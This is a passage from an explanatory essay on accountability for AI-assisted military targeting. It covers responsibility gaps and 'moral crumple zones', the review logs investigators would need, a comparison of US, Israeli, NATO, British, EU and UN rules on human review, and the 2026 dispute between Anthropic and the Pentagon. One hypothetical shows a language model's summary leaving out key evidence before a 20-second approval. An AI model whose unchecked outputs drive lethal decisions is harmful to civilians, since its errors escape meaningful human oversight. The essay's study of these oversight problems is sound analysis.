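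The strongest reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that someone who knowingly adopts an unreliable procedure is responsible for its results. Suppose a hospital director stops checking patients' blood types before transfusions because the checks take too long. When a patient dies, the director is still to blame, even though he didn't know which patient it would be. The senior officer who dropped individual checks is in a similar position. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the way armies use these systems comes down to "human decisions".

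The reply is weaker when the senior officer could not have foreseen the error. The director could not have foreseen a death caused by a hidden fault in a well-tested machine, and the officer might likewise be unable to foresee that a software update would merge two men's files. He would be responsible for testing the update properly, but perhaps not for an error that proper tests had missed. Such cases may leave a gap in responsibility, though a much smaller one than Sparrow described.

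Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who defends autonomous weapons, makes a different objection. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not a criminal either, so in his view the responsibility gap matters only if machines make it larger. Bo replies that an existing gap is no reason to accept a new one, and that nobody has good enough statistics on human error to compare the two. Even at the same error rate, a much longer target list means more civilian deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

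Bo also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander pushed for an unrealistic estimate, while the commander thinks he acted on good information. In the driver's case, the reviewer can add that the list was already approved, and the developer can say that a human was supposed to check it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

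The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Bo quotes her finding that responsibility for accidents stayed with pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying.

The reviewer is the obvious person to blame in the driver's case. An army that has promised human approval can say that the human failed, punish him for spending only 20 seconds, and keep using the software. If his superiors expected him to approve dozens of names a day without opening the files, his mistake was close to what Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, calls a "forced error", one that the rest of the system made inevitable.

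The reviewer still shares the blame, because he could have rejected doubtful names or told his superiors that the check was worthless. Some Israeli officers did insist on better evidence. His share should depend on what he could see and what he risked by refusing. It should normally be smaller than that of the officer who designed the procedure and had the power to change it.

Elish's idea also predicts more blame for operators than the military cases on public record show. Nobody disciplined the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, and the American inquiry into the deaths of Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in Somalia found nobody at fault. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer, but it also reprimanded six senior managers. A few cases can't establish a pattern, but the driver's relatives should probably expect the army to blame nobody.

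### What investigators need to see

Galić's trial had 171 witnesses and 1,268 exhibits. People in Sarajevo could testify about where the shots came from and what a sniper could have seen. In the taxi driver's case, investigators would depend on the army's own records, because no neighbour could testify about a threshold.

| Record | What it could show about the driver's death |
|---|---|
| The phone data as it stood that day | Whether the army had evidence that the phone had changed hands |
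| The version of the model and the score | Whether the software worked as its developers intended |
| The threshold, with the name of whoever last changed it | Whether officers had lowered it to get more targets |
| A copy of the reviewer's screen | Whether he could have seen that the ownership record was old |
| The files he opened, the calls he played and the time he spent | Whether he used the evidence he had |
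| Orders about checks and the results of error tests | What the senior officer knew, and when |

Scharf and Bazzy say that investigators would need "black box" data to trace how the software reached its recommendation. Such data would help, but even a perfect record of the model's calculations might be only millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. A copy of the reviewer's screen is cheaper to store and often more useful, because a judge can use it to decide what a reasonable reviewer would have done.

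The log should include decisions made away from the screen. Software can easily record the reviewer's clicks, but the senior officer may have decided in a meeting to drop the checks. An investigator who receives only the clicks will learn a lot about the reviewer, the most junior person involved, but almost nothing about the officer who set his workload.

The system should write each log entry at the time, prevent anyone from changing it afterwards, and keep a copy outside the unit that carried out the strike. Somebody must also have a reason to read the log. Random follow-up of strikes would provide one, even if the army had recorded a driver killed in the strike as a militant.

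Armies have a legitimate reason to restrict access to the full log, since it would reveal which phones they can intercept. Military prosecutors and an inspector outside the chain of command could read all of it, and judges with security clearance could settle disputes about what to release. The relatives might receive a shorter account of whether anyone had confirmed the driver's identity, and how. International investigators are in a weaker position, because the Rome Statute lets states protect national security information and countries that haven't joined the ICC generally have no duty to give the court anything.

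## What do current rules say about the quality of human review?

Most rules on military AI deal with whether a person takes part in a decision, and very few deal with what that person must be able to see or do. For example, no published military rule clearly requires an army to keep a copy of the reviewer's screen and record how long the reviewer spent on a target.

The same questions apply to every rule. Does it cover decision support systems, or only weapons? Does it require that the reviewer have access to the inputs, enough time and the authority to refuse? Does it require the army to measure how often target nominations are wrong and to log each review?

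The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. In 2026 it added a presidential memorandum and a new edition of its targeting doctrine. NATO and the British Ministry of Defence have their own policies. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, but its rules for high-risk civilian systems are a useful comparison. At the United Nations, states discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

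In the table, "no" means that the text contains no specific requirement. An army may still do the thing in practice.

| Rule | Covers decision support? | Access to inputs | Time to review | Authority to refuse | Measured error rates | Logs of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Probably not | No | No | Operators can switch functions off | Testing, but no set limit | No |
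| US presidential memorandum (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Testing methods to follow | No |
| US targeting doctrine (2026, unpublished) | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Commander decides | Not reported | Not reported |
| Israeli directives, as the military describes them | Yes | Yes | Not stated | An officer must approve | Not stated | Not stated |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Auditable data sources, but not for each target | No | Users can switch systems off | Testing, but no set limit | No |
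| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | General traceability | No | Users can switch systems off | Testing, but no set limit | No |
| British defence AI policy | Yes | Users must understand outputs | No | Not specific | Testing, but no set limit | General record-keeping |
| EU AI Act, military systems | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk civilian systems | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
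| CCW talks | No | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed |

The strictest military rule on access to inputs is Israel's, which requires an analyst to independently examine the basis for a recommendation. The directives are not public, and some officers say the army dropped this requirement for junior targets. A good rule is therefore not enough to ensure proper review, but investigators can compare actual practice with it.

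### Directive 3000.09

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

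Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile can't wait for the review that a strike on a house should get. But the directive sets no minimum, so an officer who wanted to object to a 20-second check could not cite a provision it violated.

The directive requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions and give trained operators an interface they can readily understand. These requirements would help a reviewer if they applied to the software he uses, but they probably don't, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems and Maven does not release a weapon. A lawyer could argue that they do apply, because the Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes the equipment and services a weapon depends on.

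*Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. It says this would require a new definition, which suggests that the current one falls short. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants clearer definitions, but would update the existing ones rather than replace them.

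Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, even if software found and ranked the targets. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not. A developer could therefore avoid that scrutiny by adding a step in which an operator accepts the software's targets, whatever the operator knows about them.

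In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, faults the whole vocabulary of loops, pointing out that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement (DiNapoli, 2026). Whether someone is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. By the same reasoning, B. was in the loop for each strike in Gaza, but largely outside the process that decided who looked like a militant.

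DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with "meaningful human control", established at several stages from development to use. He argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard, though disjointedly. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact than "appropriate", so the change would help only if someone also defined a test. It would mainly help by drawing attention to earlier decisions, including who set the threshold.

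Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments on automation bias, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023. He told reporters at the time that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. An American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the public.

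### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

The Pentagon's other guidance in 2026 was mostly about adopting AI faster. In a January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. One of the strategy's projects was a network of AI agents to help manage battles, from planning to strikes.

In April the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not release it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy.

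The doctrine also warns that staff must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

Asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But the statement would be true no matter how carefully the human reviewed each target, so it would apply equally to the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept".

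The doctrine says AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. This could mislead reviewers, because two platforms that copied the same old entry about Minab would agree even if the entry was wrong. Some targeting experts hope instead for an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. This is a better idea because a public map may not share the military database's errors.

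Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum requires systems to be reliable and controllable and to operate lawfully. It also orders standardised testing methods, due on 3 October, which officials are to publish "where appropriate".

The memorandum makes commanders accountable for "these obligations", meaning the obligations listed in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and American civil liberties. They do not include verifying targets abroad. Commanders already have that duty under the law of war, and the memorandum does not add to it.

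The new memorandum also rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That presumably includes a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimate. The framework also required a clear warning on intelligence reports based solely on AI output. Such a warning could have helped an Israeli commander whose report did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm. Any replacement rules may be partly secret, since the new memorandum has a classified annex.

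The Pentagon has written a stricter rule for AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It treats this code as "unverified input", which staff must review at least about as rigorously as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

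No public American rule treats an AI-generated target as unverified input. Reviewing targets calls for more care than reviewing code, because a reviewer may never find out which targets were wrong, whereas a programmer can run the code and see whether it fails.

### NATO, Britain and the European Union

The 2023 Political Declaration cannot be enforced, but it has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09 and expressly includes decision support systems. Endorsing states commit to training people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also commit to making data sources and documentation auditable by their own defence staff. Under this commitment, an engineer could audit Lavender's training data and find the civil defence workers in it, but an officer with 20 seconds to review a target would still have no right to see why the name was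 on the list.

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, including traceability and clear human responsibility. They have mattered more since the alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025. The principles require applications to be "appropriately understandable" but don't specify to whom, so a system might comply if its engineers understand it but the people reviewing its targets don't.

Britain's 2022 policy is slightly more demanding, because the relevant people must appropriately understand a system's outputs as well as the system itself. A 2024 directive turned the policy into procedures for assessing risks, testing systems and naming responsible officers. Britain also promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but that phrase is as flexible as the American one.

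The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for high-risk civilian systems show what an army would face without that exclusion. Once those rules apply, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret and override its output and stay alert to automation bias. The supplier must state how accurate the system is, and the system must keep logs automatically.

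The rules for remote facial recognition go further and require two people with the necessary training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border officials from this requirement as disproportionate. The log must contain the input data that led to the match and identify the people who checked it. The Act imposes none of these duties on a European army that uses the same software only to select people as bombing targets.

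### The United Nations talks

In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, government experts have worked on a draft covering systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A targeting system would fall outside that definition if a person approved each name, even if each approval took only seconds.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Its members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

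Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, and in October 163 states had supported one in committee that called for negotiations. But such a resolution doesn't bind states that reject it, and binding those three would matter most for changing the practices described in Gaza and Iran.

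A separate UN discussion covers military AI in general, including software that recommends targets. The General Assembly asked states for their views in December 2024, and the Red Cross submitted its 16 recommendations in response. This discussion has the right scope for rules on human review, but so far it has mainly collected opinions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute of 2026 over human control had little to do with the quality of review. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

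Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could set the limits. The department held that a private supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. The June memorandum makes this general policy by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

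The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant temporary waivers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This reading is plausible, but the text requires repeated conduct, so wanting such limits would not be enough by itself.

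After the negotiations failed, Hegseth announced in late February that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military contracts. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

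In August a judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on the second law. The majority was concerned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times.

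The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

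On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. No decision had been reported by then, so only one of the two designations still stood.

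Neither side's terms would have improved the review of a target nomination. Suppose a language model summarises the file on the market street, leaves out the call about tinned tomatoes and ranks the shop as the day's best target. An officer reads the summary for 20 seconds and approves the strike. Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous strikes wouldn't prevent this one, because a person made the final decision. "All lawful uses" would exclude it only if the review breached the duty to verify, and the contract wouldn't help anyone find out whether it had.

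Anthropic's argument about reliability applies beyond the weapons it refused to support. A model too unreliable to choose targets alone is also too unreliable to choose them for someone who can't detect its mistakes. The Pentagon says commanders remain in charge, but that doesn't solve the problem if they can't detect the mistakes either.

### What Congress has asked for

The House Democrats who wrote to the Pentagon after the Minab strike asked, among other things, whether a human had verified the target. The department could truthfully answer "yes" if someone had compared the old database entry with an old image. A better question would have been what that person looked at and how old that material was.

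At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Americans for Responsible Innovation has tried to turn that concern into law by proposing a five-second minimum, though the proposal is aimed at autonomous weapons.

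Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive its senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, and a congressional provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require notice of such waivers. These measures can help lawmakers supervise weapons that the directive covers. If it doesn't cover Maven, the Pentagon would have no senior reviews of the system to waive and would not have to report on it under these measures, however little its reviewers checked.

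### Should the law set minimum standards?

The main argument for binding standards is that armies can easily drop voluntary ones. The Israeli army reportedly dropped its checks on the names Lavender produced, and the Pentagon could cut Central Command's civilian harm team or leave it out of the planning before Minab without breaking a law. A president can also replace an earlier president's guidance with one sentence, as happened in the June memorandum. Commanders are under the most pressure to shorten reviews when they have the most targets, which is also when wrong approvals do the most harm.

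Defenders of commanders' discretion can reply that no fixed review suits every target. A rule that required two outside sources might save the shop on the market street but give a mobile missile launcher time to fire at a city. Commanders know how urgent a threat is and what their staff can find out, and the law already requires them to take feasible precautions. The June memorandum adds that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, so an army bound by slow rules might lose to one without them. Precise public rules could also help an enemy hide. If the law required a drone image from the past 24 hours, fighters would learn to keep still when a drone was overhead.

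Staff might also satisfy the rule without doing the checks it requires. A reviewer who must tick a box marked "independent source" can tick it for an informant who only repeated what the first source said.

These are good arguments against requiring the same number of sources or minutes of review for every target. They are much weaker arguments against requiring logs, because software can record what a reviewer opened without delaying a strike. Hiding a record's age from the reviewer also has no obvious military purpose. Letting reviewers refuse doubtful nominations without punishment does not reduce a commander's discretion, since the commander can overrule them and approve the target under his own name.

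Lawmakers could instead limit the share of approved targets that are wrong, measured on a random sample, and let commanders decide how to meet that limit. In the earlier example, 10% of nominations were wrong. If the limit were 5%, the hurried review would fail because 9.1% of the targets it approved were wrong, while the careful review would pass with 2.4%. A commander with better data might pass with a shorter review.

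Such a limit would work only if the count were accurate. An army that recorded police officers as fighters, or everyone it killed as a militant, would pass, so someone outside the chain of command would have to check the sample. Officers might also treat 5% as an allowance, although the law would still require them to verify each target.

The Pentagon may need much of this information for its own purposes. It is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, and the officials in charge have promised that it will choose which systems to expand based on exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. To avoid counting strikes on the wrong building as successes, the department would have to investigate who was inside the buildings it hit. It could send the results to Congress in secret if publishing them would help an enemy.
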